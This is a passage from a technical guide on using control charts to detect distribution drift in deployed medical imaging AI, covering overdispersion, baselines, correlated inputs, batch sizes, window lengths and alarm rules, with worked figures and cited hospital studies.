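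The number of images may also vary from day to day. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, evaluate a version of the individuals chart whose limits widen when a batch is small. In their example from a Danish diabetes clinic, the average blood-sugar measure for April 2020 was above the limit on an ordinary individuals chart. The clinic saw unusually few children that month because of the COVID-19 lockdown, and the point fell within the I′-chart's wider limits.

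The width of the I′-chart's limits is proportional to 1/√n, which is right for sampling noise but not for day-to-day variation. Suppose the hospital has 400 images on weekdays and 100 on weekend days, with σ = 1 and t = 0.1. The true standard deviation of the daily mean is 0.112 on weekdays and 0.141 at weekends, a ratio of 1.26. But the I′-chart's limits are twice as wide at weekends as on weekdays, so if they are right for weekdays, they are about 60% too wide at weekends. When daily counts vary this much, it is better to set the limits at ±3√(t² + σ²/n), using each day's own n.

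Counts need a similar correction, including the count of extreme scores that a hospital might chart alongside the mean. If each of n images independently has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, the daily fraction has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Fractions that vary more than this are overdispersed. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, proposes measuring the excess instead of assuming there is none. For day i, with fraction pᵢ and overall fraction p̄, the steps are

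zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ),

σ_z = (average of |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|) / 1.128,

limits = p̄ ± 3 σ_z √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ).

If sampling noise is the only source of variation, σ_z is close to 1 and the limits are the usual ones.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online guide, gives data that show how large the correction can be. Over 20 weeks, with about 280,000 visits a week, staff in English emergency departments saw 95.3% of patients within four hours. Ordinary limits lie 0.12 percentage points on either side of this overall figure, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Applying Laney's formulas to these counts gives σ_z of about 10.6 and limits 1.3 points on either side, which contain every week.

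Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, several of 41 hospitals looked like outliers before a correction for overdispersion. After the correction, only two did, one with worse results than expected and one with better.

Like the I′-chart, Laney's method scales its limits by 1/√n, so it works best when daily counts are fairly similar.

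### The uncertainty of the baseline itself

A baseline is a sample of days, so the limits calculated from it are uncertain. With k independent days, the estimated mean has a standard error of √(V/k). In the example, this is 0.018 for 60 days, which is small compared with the limits of ±0.42. The error in the estimated standard deviation matters more, and is typically about 1/√(2(k − 1)) of the true value. The table shows how an error of this size, in either direction, changes the false-alarm rate of three-standard-deviation limits.

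| Baseline days | Typical error in the standard deviation | Time between false alarms if the estimate is too low by this much | Same, if too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 84 days | 2,000 days |
| 60 | 9% | 155 days | 950 days |
| 250 | 4.5% | 240 days | 580 days |

Anhøj and colleagues regard limits as less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. The table suggests that 20 days are enough to start a chart but not to guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes a related distinction between the performance of one chart and the average over all the baselines that might have occurred. Even when that average is good, a hospital whose own baseline happened to be unusually calm can get too many false alarms.

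The hospital can protect itself by widening the limits. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) does this by resampling the baseline, so that the chart has a high probability of an acceptable false-alarm rate. If the daily means are normally distributed, the hospital can skip the resampling and set the limits at 3.4 estimated standard deviations for a 60-day baseline, or 3.8 for a 20-day one. These limits have about a 90% chance of being at least as wide as true three-standard-deviation limits. Wider limits make real shifts harder to detect, so a longer baseline is better if one is available.

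### Several inputs from one patient

The term σ²/n applies when the n scores are independent, but one computed tomography (CT) scan can produce hundreds of slices, and slices from the same patient tend to have similar scores. Zamzmi and colleagues used both CT slices of three-dimensional scans and a chest X-ray collection with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients.

Suppose each patient contributes m images and any two scores from the same patient have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n scores contains n terms of σ² and n(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of images from the same patient. Dividing by n² gives

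variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent inputs would give, known as the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 100 slices from 5 patients, m = 20. If ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 100/10.5, or about 9.5, and the standard error is 0.32 instead of 0.1. Limits of ±0.3 would then flag 35% of normal days even with t = 0. Taking more slices from the same patients barely increases the effective sample size. It is 9.95 for a thousand slices and cannot exceed 10 with any number of slices.

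When patients contribute different numbers of images, m becomes the sum of the squared image counts per patient, divided by n. For example, if one patient contributes 40 slices and 60 patients contribute one image each, m is 16.6 and the effective sample size of these 100 images is only about 11. A sensible solution is to average the scores within each patient first and then average over patients. This gives 61 nearly independent values and stops the patient with 40 slices from dominating the mean.

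Neighbouring video frames are even more alike. If the correlation is r between adjacent frames and falls geometrically with the time between frames, a long recording of n frames has an effective sample size of about n(1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.99, an average over 10,000 frames is about as precise as an average over 50 independent ones.

Limits set from the observed spread of daily means already include these correlations, provided that the number of patients and the number of images per patient stay about the same. However, estimating t from V − σ²/n counts the similarity between slices as day-to-day variation, so the hospital might wrongly conclude that scanning more patients would not make the daily mean more precise. Replacing n with the effective sample size corrects this.

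Repeat scans of the same patient make neighbouring days resemble each other. If an intensive-care patient has an X-ray every morning for two weeks, that patient's unusual score enters 14 daily means. Successive differences then give too low an estimate of how much normal days vary.

### Weekdays, seasons and sites

Some day-to-day variation is predictable. Suppose weekend images score 0.2 higher than weekday images because outpatient clinics close and a larger share of the patients are seriously ill. This difference gives the daily means a standard deviation of 0.09, so it would account for most of a t of 0.1. If the hospital subtracts the expected weekday or weekend value from each daily mean, t falls to 0.04 and the limits for a day with 100 images narrow from ±0.42 to ±0.33. The chance of an alarm on a given day after a shift of 0.3 rises from 19% to 40%.

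One method is to keep separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, tested this on daily counts of patients with particular symptoms. They added artificial cases to real data and measured how often the system detected them, keeping the overall alarm rate at 1%. Separate 28-day baselines raised sensitivity from 79.4% to 82.0% at US military clinics, which had far fewer visits at weekends. Hospital emergency departments were about equally busy all week, and sensitivity there fell from 64.8% to 62.1% because the separate baselines had to include older data to get enough days of each type.

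Lengthening the baseline from 7 to 28 days helped more, raising sensitivity from 70.8% to 79.4% in the clinics and from 53.6% to 64.8% in the emergency departments. Tokars and colleagues found that a longer baseline helps by making the estimated standard deviation more stable, and that it does not improve the prediction. A New York City test, described in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, could not detect this benefit because it measured error in the predicted count. Neither change made much difference to that error, and the city kept a 7-day baseline.

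These studies used counts of visits, which probably depend on the weekday more than average OOD scores do, so a hospital should check its own baseline before splitting it by weekday. It should also check public holidays, because a holiday Monday may look more like a Sunday. *Correcting for day of the week and public holiday effects* (Buckingham-Jeffery, Morbey and colleagues, 2017) identifies holidays as a further complication in data from family doctors.

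The hospital can account for several patterns at once with a regression, fitted to the baseline data, that predicts each day's mean from the day of the week, the time of year and perhaps the share of images from each scanner. It then charts the difference between the actual and predicted means. Feng and colleagues suggest this for known sources of variation such as season. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) similarly adjusts the expected outputs of X-ray models for age and sex.

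Adjusting for a variable hides changes in that variable. If a hospital adjusts for age, its chart will no longer show that patients are getting older, which may be the change it wanted to detect. Adjusting for the calendar is safer, but measuring a seasonal pattern takes at least a year of data, and with only one year it is hard to distinguish a seasonal pattern from a trend.

It often helps to chart each site and scanner separately. Suppose five sites each send 100 images a day and the scores at one site rise by 0.3. That rise is three standard errors on the site's own chart, but it raises the pooled mean by only 0.06, which is 1.3 standard errors for 500 images. In general, pooling k equal sites divides the signal from a shift at one site, measured in standard errors, by √k. A pooled chart is still useful because it multiplies the signal by √k when all the sites shift together. The pooled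 mean can also change when no site has changed, because a site with higher scores sends a larger share of the images.

In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) compared pooled and local monitoring in a simulation. Their model uses breast scans to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumour. They treated four data sources as separate sites, gave each its own monitoring program (the "agent"), and inserted artificial shifts into the model's output probabilities. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each new batch of outputs with reference outputs.

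| Monitoring scheme | Share of shifted batches detected | Share of normal batches correctly passed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled | 55% | 93% | 0.671 |
| Separate sites, pooled reference | 90% | 65% | 0.723 |
| Separate sites, own references | 86% | 86% | 0.774 |

The F1 score combines the share of shifted batches detected with the share of alarms that were correct. Pooled monitoring missed nearly half of the shifted batches but gave the fewest false alarms. Comparing each site with a pooled reference gave false alarms on 35% of normal batches, as one would expect if sites normally differ. The evidence for local references is only moderate, because the shifts were artificial, the monitor tracked outputs rather than OOD scores, and two sites had references of 11 and 14 patients.

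Merkow and colleagues found that drift differed between sites when the pandemic began. Their measure of drift rose in the emergency room and stayed high. In an outpatient operating room, the number of X-rays fell, the measure became less certain, and the data had a 50-day gap. After the gap, the images there resembled the earlier ones again.

Limits from one site may not suit another either. *KAISEN* (2026), a system that monitors clinical risk models for unfairness between patient groups, detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts at one alarm setting but also raised 27 false alarms. The threshold was too high for the baseline of one patient group, where the system missed shifts and raised almost no false alarms, and too low for that of another, where it missed no shifts but raised most of the false alarms.

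The extra charts also add false alarms. Five independent sites together produce about one every 74 days. A site with very few images may be better off sharing a chart with a similar site.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline stays the same until someone replaces it. A rolling baseline moves forward each day. For example, a monitor might compare today's mean with the average of the previous 30 days. Tokars and colleagues used rolling baselines that left out the two days before the test day, so that the start of an outbreak would not raise the expected count. Rolling baselines suit outbreak detection because the target is a sudden increase and slow seasonal changes are a nuisance. The experiments by Tokars and colleagues measured detection of one-day increases, so they provide no evidence about slow drift.

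Slow drift is the main weakness of a rolling baseline. Suppose the average score rises steadily by 0.01σ a day. The previous 30 daily means are between 1 and 30 days old, or 15.5 days on average, so their mean lags behind today's expected value by

15.5 × 0.01σ = 0.155σ.

The expected gap between each new day's mean and the moving baseline stays at 0.155σ, even after a year, when the population has moved by 3.65σ. With 100 images a day and t = 0.1, this gap is about one standard deviation of the daily mean. The daily mean would cross the limits on roughly one day in 36, and staff might well dismiss these scattered alarms as noise. With a fixed baseline, the expected daily mean would cross the ±0.42 limit after about six weeks.

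A rolling baseline also absorbs sudden shifts. Fifteen days after the daily average jumps by 0.3, half of the 30-day baseline comes from after the jump, and the gap between the daily average and the baseline has shrunk to about 0.15. After 30 days the gap is zero, although the patients are still different from those before the jump.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a real gradual drift of this kind at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation. One of the 48 inputs to its model for predicting hospital admissions was each patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme. The results had been stable since the training period in January 2018, but a change of laboratory test kit altered them in March 2023. Their distribution drifted from the original over the next 18 months, probably because patients had new tests at different times. Clalit's monitoring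 system detected the change in mid-2023. A comparison with the previous 30 days would have shown only a small part of it at any one time. The input had little influence on the model, so the drift did not noticeably harm its predictions.

A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date. At Massachusetts General Hospital, the drift measure rose in mid-March 2020 and remained high until the data ended in mid-2021. A chart that stays above its limit cannot signal a second change. Merkow and colleagues therefore tested a new reference period, October to December 2020, and the measure returned to its normal range. They recommend replacing the reference only after an audit confirms that the model performs acceptably on the new data.

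Software can also update the baseline automatically, but only when it finds no drift. Rafael-Palou and colleagues tried this for sites without their own reference data, starting from the pooled reference and gradually giving more weight to local outputs. The F1 score was 0.743, between the scores for a pooled reference and for each site's own reference. Updating only when no drift is found helps keep sudden shifts out of the baseline, but drift too slow to trigger the test would still get in. The study did not test slow drift because its simulated shifts were abrupt.

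For most hospitals, a fixed baseline that staff replace deliberately is safer. The hospital should also keep charting daily means against the original baseline, because a series of replacements can hide a slow drift just as a rolling mean does. If staff accept four successive changes of 0.2 in the same direction as harmless, only the chart against the original baseline will show the full change of 0.8.

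## Choosing the batch size and the time window

Once a hospital has estimated σ and t from its baseline, it can calculate how many inputs each point on the chart should summarise. This number depends mostly on how small a shift the hospital wants to detect. Detecting a small shift requires many inputs, which take days or weeks to arrive unless the model is used heavily.

### How many inputs one batch needs

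Leave day-to-day variation aside for the moment, and let d be the shift in the average score, measured in standard deviations of a single score. The shift then moves the mean of n independent inputs by d√n standard errors. The control limit lies three standard errors from the centre line. For a 90% chance of an alarm, only 10% of the shifted batch means may fall short of that limit, which requires the new average to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. Therefore

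d√n = 3 + 1.28 = 4.28,

n = (4.28 / d)².

Replacing 1.28 with 0 or 2.33 gives the batch size for a 50% or 99% chance.

| Shift d | Inputs for a 50% chance of an alarm | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 73 | 113 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 204 | 315 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 458 | 709 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 1,832 | 2,837 |

Detecting a shift half as large requires a batch four times as large. If only a fraction e of the inputs changes, d falls from D to eD, so detecting a shift confined to a small group of patients can require thousands of images. The n in the formula is the effective sample size, so 73 slices from four patients provide less information than images from 73 patients.

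Factories face the same trade-off. Advantive's *How should the subgroup size be selected for an X-bar chart?* illustrates it with a beer bottler whose fills have a standard deviation of 0.12 ounces. By the formula above, 18 bottles would give a 90% chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation. Hospitals usually need much larger batches because patients vary so much that a shift worth knowing about may be only a fifth of a standard deviation.

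### Daily or weekly batches

Suppose 100 images arrive each day and the average score shifts by 0.2. That is two standard errors of the daily mean, so a daily chart has a 16% chance of an alarm each day. The mean of a week's 700 images has a standard error of 0.038. The same shift is 5.3 of these standard errors, so a weekly chart has about a 99% chance of an alarm after a full week of shifted scores.

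This comparison makes the weekly chart look better than it is. The daily chart is checked seven times in the same week, with a 70% chance of at least one alarm, which may come on the first day. A shift may also start partway through the week, so that the first weekly mean mixes shifted and unshifted days. The table gives the average detection delay if the shift is equally likely to start on any day of the week and both charts have limits at three standard errors.

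| Shift | Daily chart | Weekly chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 days | 6 days |
| 0.2 | 6 days | 7.5 days |
| 0.1 | 44 days | 21 days |

The daily chart detects the larger shifts sooner than the weekly chart, but the smallest much later. The weekly chart also gives far fewer false alarms, about one every 370 weeks, or seven years. If the hospital narrows the weekly limits to 2.35 standard errors, both charts give about one false alarm a year, and the weekly chart's delay in detecting a shift of 0.2 falls to 6.6 days. The two charts then perform about equally well for a shift of this size, considering only sampling noise.

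Day-to-day variation strengthens the case for longer windows. With m inputs on each of k days, and independent day-to-day variation,

variance of the mean = (t² + σ²/m) / k.

The number of days, k, divides both terms, but the number of inputs per day, m, divides only the second. The next table applies the formula to a shift of 0.2 with σ = 1, t = 0.1 and limits at three standard deviations of the plotted mean.

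| Batch | Standard deviation of the mean | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images on one day | 0.141 | 1.4 | 5.6% |
| 700 images on one day | 0.107 | 1.9 | 13% |
| Unlimited images on one day | 0.100 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 100 images on each of seven days | 0.053 | 3.7 | 77% |

Scoring more inputs on one day doesn't average out day-to-day variation, so it helps less than scoring inputs on more days. A hospital that scores 700 images on a single day is only modestly more likely to detect a shift than one that scores 100. If it spreads the same 700 images over a week, it is likely to detect the shift.

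The number of days needed for a 90% chance of an alarm is (4.28/d)² × (t² + 1/m). For a shift of 0.2, that is about nine days at 100 images a day and nearly five with unlimited images. One day's data cannot give a 90% chance of catching a shift smaller than 4.28t, which is 0.43 here, however many images it includes. Catching a shift of 0.5 with the same probability from one day's data takes 274 images, compared with 73 if there were no day-to-day variation.

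These figures assume that harmless deviations are independent from one day to the next, but a cold spell or a crowded ward may last several days. If the correlation between deviations is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each extra day between them, averaging over seven days reduces day-to-day variation only as much as averaging over three independent days would. The shift of 0.2 then equals 2.9 standard deviations of the weekly mean instead of 3.7.

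The safest way to set weekly limits is to use the observed spread of weekly means, but a 60-day baseline contains only eight full weeks. A standard deviation estimated from eight weekly means is typically off by about 27%, compared with 9% for one estimated from 60 daily means. NannyML's *Chunking Considerations*, part of the documentation for an open-source monitoring library, calls six baseline batches a reasonable minimum though "far from optimal", and the software warns users who have fewer. With a short baseline, a reasonable choice is the larger of two estimates, the daily standard deviation divided by √7 and the standard deviation of the weekly means.

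Windows of whole weeks also keep the number of weekend days constant. A 28-day window always contains eight, while a 30-day window contains eight, nine or ten, depending on where it starts. If weekend images score higher, the mean of a 30-day window will rise and fall slightly even when nothing else has changed.

A hospital can run both a daily chart to detect large shifts and a weekly chart to detect small ones. The two charts use the same scores, and the weekly chart adds very few false alarms. A CUSUM chart, which Luis and colleagues applied to the outputs of chest X-ray models, combines data across days without fixing the window length in advance.

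### Sample size in the Ontario experiments

Kore and colleagues used the Ontario X-rays to study the effect of sample size, but they compared sets of images instead of charting daily means. They represented each image by 512 features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images) and the 14 outputs of the diagnostic model. They measured the maximum mean discrepancy between an earlier set of images and a later one. To get a p-value, they shuffled the images between the two sets many times and counted how often the shuffled sets differed as much as the real ones.

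Most experiments used artificial shifts. The earlier set was a representative sample of 4,000 patients' images. The later set was the same size, but between 5% and 50% of its images were drawn from a single group, such as men or patients from one hospital site, and the rest were drawn as before. Each draw was repeated ten times.

The increase needed for detection depended heavily on which patients were added. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough, while patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. This is partly because people over 65 already made up 62% of the patients, so adding more of them changes the mixture less than adding young adults, who made up 6%. But a group's initial share can't be the whole explanation, because extra inpatients (57% of patients) were easier to detect than extra outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not say why.

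The AUROC stayed nearly flat in most of these experiments, as it had when COVID-19 arrived. Adding patients from particular hospital sites changed each performance measure, averaged over all diseases, by less than 3%. Performance on individual diseases was more sensitive, but noisy.

To study sample size, Kore and colleagues varied the number of images while adding men to the later set. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when half of the later set came only from men. With 4,000, it fell below the usual threshold of 0.05 when the increase in men reached 40%. The hospitals contributed an average of about 130 usable images a day to the study, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month there and perhaps many months at a small clinic. Kore and colleagues warn that detection may then come too late for prompt intervention.

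The figure of 4,000 images does not carry over to a chart of daily means. The test behind it compared two samples of equal size, so both contributed sampling noise. For a simple difference of means, this alone would double the number of images needed compared with a chart centred on a long baseline. The discrepancy also combines hundreds of features, many of which may have nothing to do with sex, whereas a single OOD score may respond strongly to a patient's sex or not at all.

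In a rough calculation where half of the usual patients are men, the 40% increase raises their share to 70%. If men's scores average half a standard deviation above women's, the overall mean rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations, and the formula requires 1,832 images to detect that rise. If men and women have the same average score, the mean doesn't change, so averaging more images won't reveal the shift.

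In the COVID-19 experiment, Kore and colleagues used only 500 images per set. They drew the images from two 30-day periods, 30 days apart, and moved both periods forward through time. Those 500 images were enough to detect the pandemic but not a large surplus of men. This is good evidence that the batch size needed depends on the shift.

*AEGIS*, a system for overseeing medical AI after approval, tested a much larger shift by comparing batches of patients from the reference hospital with batches from a different hospital, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 34 features. The drift score separated them with an AUROC of 0.82 at 25 patients per batch and 1.00 at 100 or more. At the alarm threshold fixed in advance, however, detection reached 100% only at 500 patients. A batch can therefore be large enough for the score to rank shifted batches above normal ones but too small for the threshold to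 catch every shifted batch. The test produced no false alarms, but its normal batches were random draws from one hospital's records, so they lacked the day-to-day variation that could cause false alarms.

### Overlapping windows

A p-value depends on the size of a change and the number of images. Suppose the mean score is 0.05 above its expected value. With 100 images, that is half a standard error, and the p-value is 0.62. With 10,000 images, it is five standard errors, and the p-value is below one in a million. A chart of p-values will therefore change when the hospital gets busier, even if the mix of patients stays the same.

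This is one reason to prefer a chart in the units of the score. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, reached a similar view while building a monitor for chest X-ray models. They compared recent images with a reference year, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for continuous measurements and chi-squared tests for categories. They found the p-values noisy and inconsistent, so they tracked the test statistics, which measure the difference between the two sets more directly. Their monitor combined the statistics for image metadata, autoencoder features and model outputs into one number.

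CheXstray used a 30-day window that moved forward one day at a time. The test data were a Spanish hospital's images from 2014, about 32 a day. When Soin and colleagues let side-view X-rays into a stream meant only for frontal ones, the model's AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the monitor's score fell too. When only side views remained, both fell further. The experiment shows that a 30-day window can track failures this large, but it gives little guidance on whether 30 days is the right length.

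When a hospital moves a 30-day window forward each day, each new mean includes only one new day of data. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, so their means have a correlation of about 0.97 even when the days themselves are independent, and alarms come in runs. Suppose a routing error sends the model a day of unsuitable scans and raises that day's mean by 2.5. With 100 images a day and t = 0.1, the limits for a 30-day mean are ±0.077. The bad day adds 0.083 to the moving mean, which keeps its expected value above the upper limit until that day leaves the window a month later. Staff may mistake the resulting 30 alarms in a row for a persistent problem.

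The second drawback of a long window is delay. After j days of a shift d, a 30-day mean has moved by only jd/30. A daily chart would almost certainly catch a shift of 1 on the first day, but the expected 30-day mean takes three days to cross its limit. The long window is faster for a shift of 0.2, taking about 12 days compared with an average of 18 for the daily chart. It can also stay in alarm for weeks after someone has fixed the fault.

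Merkow and colleagues, who developed CheXstray's successor, provide a real example. Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020. If every window ending after that date counts as shifted, their monitor missed 27 of 479 shifted windows. Setting the start of the shift 7, 15 and 30 days later reduced the misses to 20, 12 and 0. These numbers fit a single unbroken run of misses, with the first alarm about 27 days after the declaration. Both the window and the alarm threshold, which was deliberately very high, contributed to the delay.

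Overlapping windows can easily make a single success look like hundreds. The 479 windows here contain the equivalent of about 16 separate 30-day periods, all following one event, so they should not count as 479 tests of the monitor.

Merkow and colleagues also tried windows of 15 and 45 days. The longer window reacted later and smoothed out rapid changes, but its values were less uncertain. They advise sites with fewer scans to consider longer windows. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which monitors estimated error rather than OOD scores, likewise found short windows better for abrupt changes and long ones better for gradual changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital records, used a 14-day window, partly because patients stayed just under two weeks on average. A window also takes time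 to fill, which *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* left out of its timings.

### Daily, weekly and yearly checks in practice

These experiments each used one window for every kind of change, but hospital staff who run many models tend to need several windows. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms developed by its own staff. Daily checks are for faults that need immediate attention, such as a crashed program or a computer running out of memory. Weekly checks cover usage, failures and data drift, using control charts among other tools. Checking weekly reveals trends that are hard to see from one day to the next, and leaves time to act before the effects on patient care get worse. Each algorithm also has an annual review.

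No single batch size would suit all 17 algorithms, because the clinic runs them at different volumes. The table gives the formula's results for four of them, ignoring day-to-day variation and assuming each run is an independent input.

| Algorithm | Runs a week | Time to collect 73 inputs (d = 0.5) | Time to collect 458 inputs (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body composition from CT | 8,158 | 1.5 hours | 9 hours |
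| Liver and spleen volumes from CT | 451 | 1 day | 1 week |
| Nerve-tract mapping from MRI | 29 | 2.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Processing of multi-energy CT | 3 | 24 weeks | 3 years |

A chart of average scores is not a practical way to detect small shifts for the last algorithm, and having someone review every scan would be no less practical. For the first algorithm, sampling noise barely limits the choice of window, so day-to-day variation will determine its length.

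A chart of mean scores needs a chart of the number of inputs beside it, because an empty batch has no mean. Two of the clinic's algorithms stopped receiving images, the nerve-tract algorithm because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, and the prostate algorithm after changes to the technical infrastructure. A chart of mean scores would have been blank each time, but the control charts and a weekly email of run counts both showed the drop to zero.

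Some patterns only show up in a year's worth of cases, even with a good daily chart. For example, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on some scans, and the failures looked different from one another when staff investigated them individually. The 2024 annual review pooled the cases and traced the failures to large images and thin slices, which often came from a new type of CT scanner.

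Cook and colleagues check for drift in image settings and patient characteristics, not OOD scores, and they report no detection rates. Their account is useful evidence of which routines a busy department can sustain, but it is not enough to determine whether a daily or weekly mean detects shifts better.

### Fixed periods or fixed counts

A batch can cover a fixed period, such as a day, or a fixed number of inputs, such as the latest 500. NannyML's *Chunking* offers both. Batches with equal counts have equal sampling noise, and SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts* notes that control limits are typically flat lines when the sample size is constant. With fixed periods, the count can vary, so the limits have to be wider for smaller batches.

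Flat limits are convenient, but they account only for sampling noise. At 100 images a day, a batch of 700 spans seven days, and with t = 0.1 its mean has a standard deviation of 0.053. If 700 images arrive in two days during a busier period, the standard deviation rises to 0.080. A fixed count can also produce one batch made up mostly of weekend patients and another with none.

A more serious weakness of fixed-count batches is that they take longer to fill when the number of patients falls, which is often a sign that something has changed. A 500-image batch that normally takes five days would take nearly 17 if volume dropped to 30 images a day. At the start of the pandemic, Kore and colleagues had to extend their 30-day periods to reach 500 images. For most hospitals, fixed periods are the better choice because they keep the weekdays balanced and deliver a result on schedule.

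NannyML can also divide the data into a set number of batches. This is the default, with ten batches. According to the documentation, batch sizes may then differ greatly between the baseline and the monitored data. If the baseline has 10,000 inputs and the monitored data has 80,000, the batches contain 1,000 and 8,000 inputs. Limits based on the sampling noise of the smaller batches would be 2.8 times too wide for the larger ones.

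### Days with few inputs

When each batch covers a fixed period, the limits of ±3√(t² + σ²/n) widen on days with fewer images. In the running example, they are ±0.42 for 100 images, ±0.67 for 25 and ±0.99 for ten. NannyML's *Calculating Sampling Error* describes a band of three standard errors calculated from each batch's size, which accounts for σ²/n but not t².

Small batches can cause extra false alarms even with wide limits, because the three-standard-error rule assumes that batch means are roughly normal. This assumption holds for large batches of almost any score but can fail for small batches of a skewed one. If single scores follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones, the mean of 100 scores exceeds its upper limit about 0.3% of the time. The mean of five scores exceeds its limit 0.9% of the time, about seven times the rate for normal scores.

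Small batches are a bigger problem for methods with a fixed threshold. Singh raised an alarm whenever the population stability index exceeded 0.2, regardless of batch size. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference set, sampling noise alone adds about 9/n to this index, where n is the batch size. That is 0.18 for 50 inputs, almost the whole threshold, and 0.045 for 200. In Singh's simulation without drift, false alarms occurred on 29 of 30 days with batches of 100 inputs, 12 with 150, and fewer than two with 200.

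A minimum count prevents some of these errors. Soin and colleagues skipped any 30-day window with fewer than 150 exams. For the remaining windows, they tried to remove the effect of sample size by drawing 2,500 exams from each window with replacement, repeating this 20 times and averaging the results. But drawing 2,500 times from the same 150 exams adds no information about the patients. Merkow and colleagues later replaced this step because it hid how uncertain the results from small windows were. Their method compares each window with random subsets of the reference data that are the same size as the window, and plots a band that widens when there are few images.

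A hospital can use the formula to set its minimum number of images per day. If a day has too few images to detect any shift the hospital cares about, the hospital can combine that day with the next or include it only in the weekly chart. It should still record that day's image count, since several nearly empty days in a row need an explanation.

### Very large batches

A batch can also be so large that a harmless change becomes statistically significant. Including t in the limits mostly solves this problem, because it keeps them at least as wide as ±3t, or ±0.3 in the example. When batches differ from one another, JMP's *Control Charts to Monitor More Than One Source of Variation* recommends a three-way chart. It plots the differences between successive batch means, the spread within each batch, and the batch means themselves, with limits based on how much those means vary.

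Even these limits can be too narrow if normal days are very similar. With t = 0.02 and 10,000 images a day, the limits on a weekly mean would be ±0.025. In that case, the hospital should decide on the smallest shift that would justify an investigation and keep the limits at least that wide.

A service with 10,000 images a day can also keep a separate daily chart for each scanner or clinic, so that a fault on one scanner is not diluted in a pooled mean. Detecting a shift of 0.2 takes 458 images, so the service has enough for about 20 charts.

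## Setting the alarm rule

An alarm rule decides which daily means call for an investigation. The common rules all start by standardising the daily mean:

z = (daily mean − expected mean) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of normal daily means, estimated from the baseline period. In the X-ray example, with 100 images a day and t = 0.1, s is 0.141, so a daily mean of 0.27 gives z = 1.9. The rules differ mainly in how much use they make of earlier days.

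### The cost of false alarms

Limits at three standard deviations give a false alarm every 370 days on average, but the gaps between false alarms vary widely. If normal daily means are independent, a hospital has an 8% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days and a 37% chance of none in the first year.

One false alarm a year is manageable for a single chart, but fifty independent charts at that rate produce about one a week. If each alarm takes four hours to investigate, false alarms take up about 200 hours a year. If the same charts also detect five real shifts in that year, only one alarm in 11 is real. Bourazas (2026) warns in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, that too many false alarms reduce trust in a chart and may lead people to ignore the real ones. The usual approach, which Feng and colleagues also recommend for clinical AI, is to fix an acceptable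 false-alarm rate first and then choose the rule with the shortest detection delay.

A significance level of 5% is far too loose for a daily test. Over 30 independent normal days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Overlapping samples reduce this chance but don't eliminate it. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) simulated a program that tests a growing sample of normal values 81 times, once after each value from the 20th to the 100th. At the 5% level, the program raised at least one false alarm in 23% of runs. With 81 independent samples, the chance would be 98%.

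How many false alarms to accept depends on what people do after an alarm. Ackerman and colleagues scored their detectors with a penalty of 1,000 for a false alarm and 250 for a missed change. Those weights might suit a company that retrains its model after every alarm. A hospital where each alarm takes an afternoon's work could reasonably reverse them.

### Single-day rules and run rules

The Shewhart rule raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3. It uses only the current day, so it suits large, sudden shifts. After a shift of δ standard deviations of the daily mean, the average delay is

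1 / (Φ(δ − 3) + Φ(−δ − 3)) days,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and an alarm on the first shifted day counts as a delay of one day. That gives 2 days for δ = 3 but 44 days for δ = 1.

Run rules look for suspicious patterns inside the limits. Bourazas lists the four that Western Electric published in its 1956 handbook, which raise an alarm after any of the following, counting points on one side of the centre line only:

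- one point beyond three standard deviations
- two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations
- four out of five successive points beyond one standard deviation
- eight successive points on the same side of the centre line.

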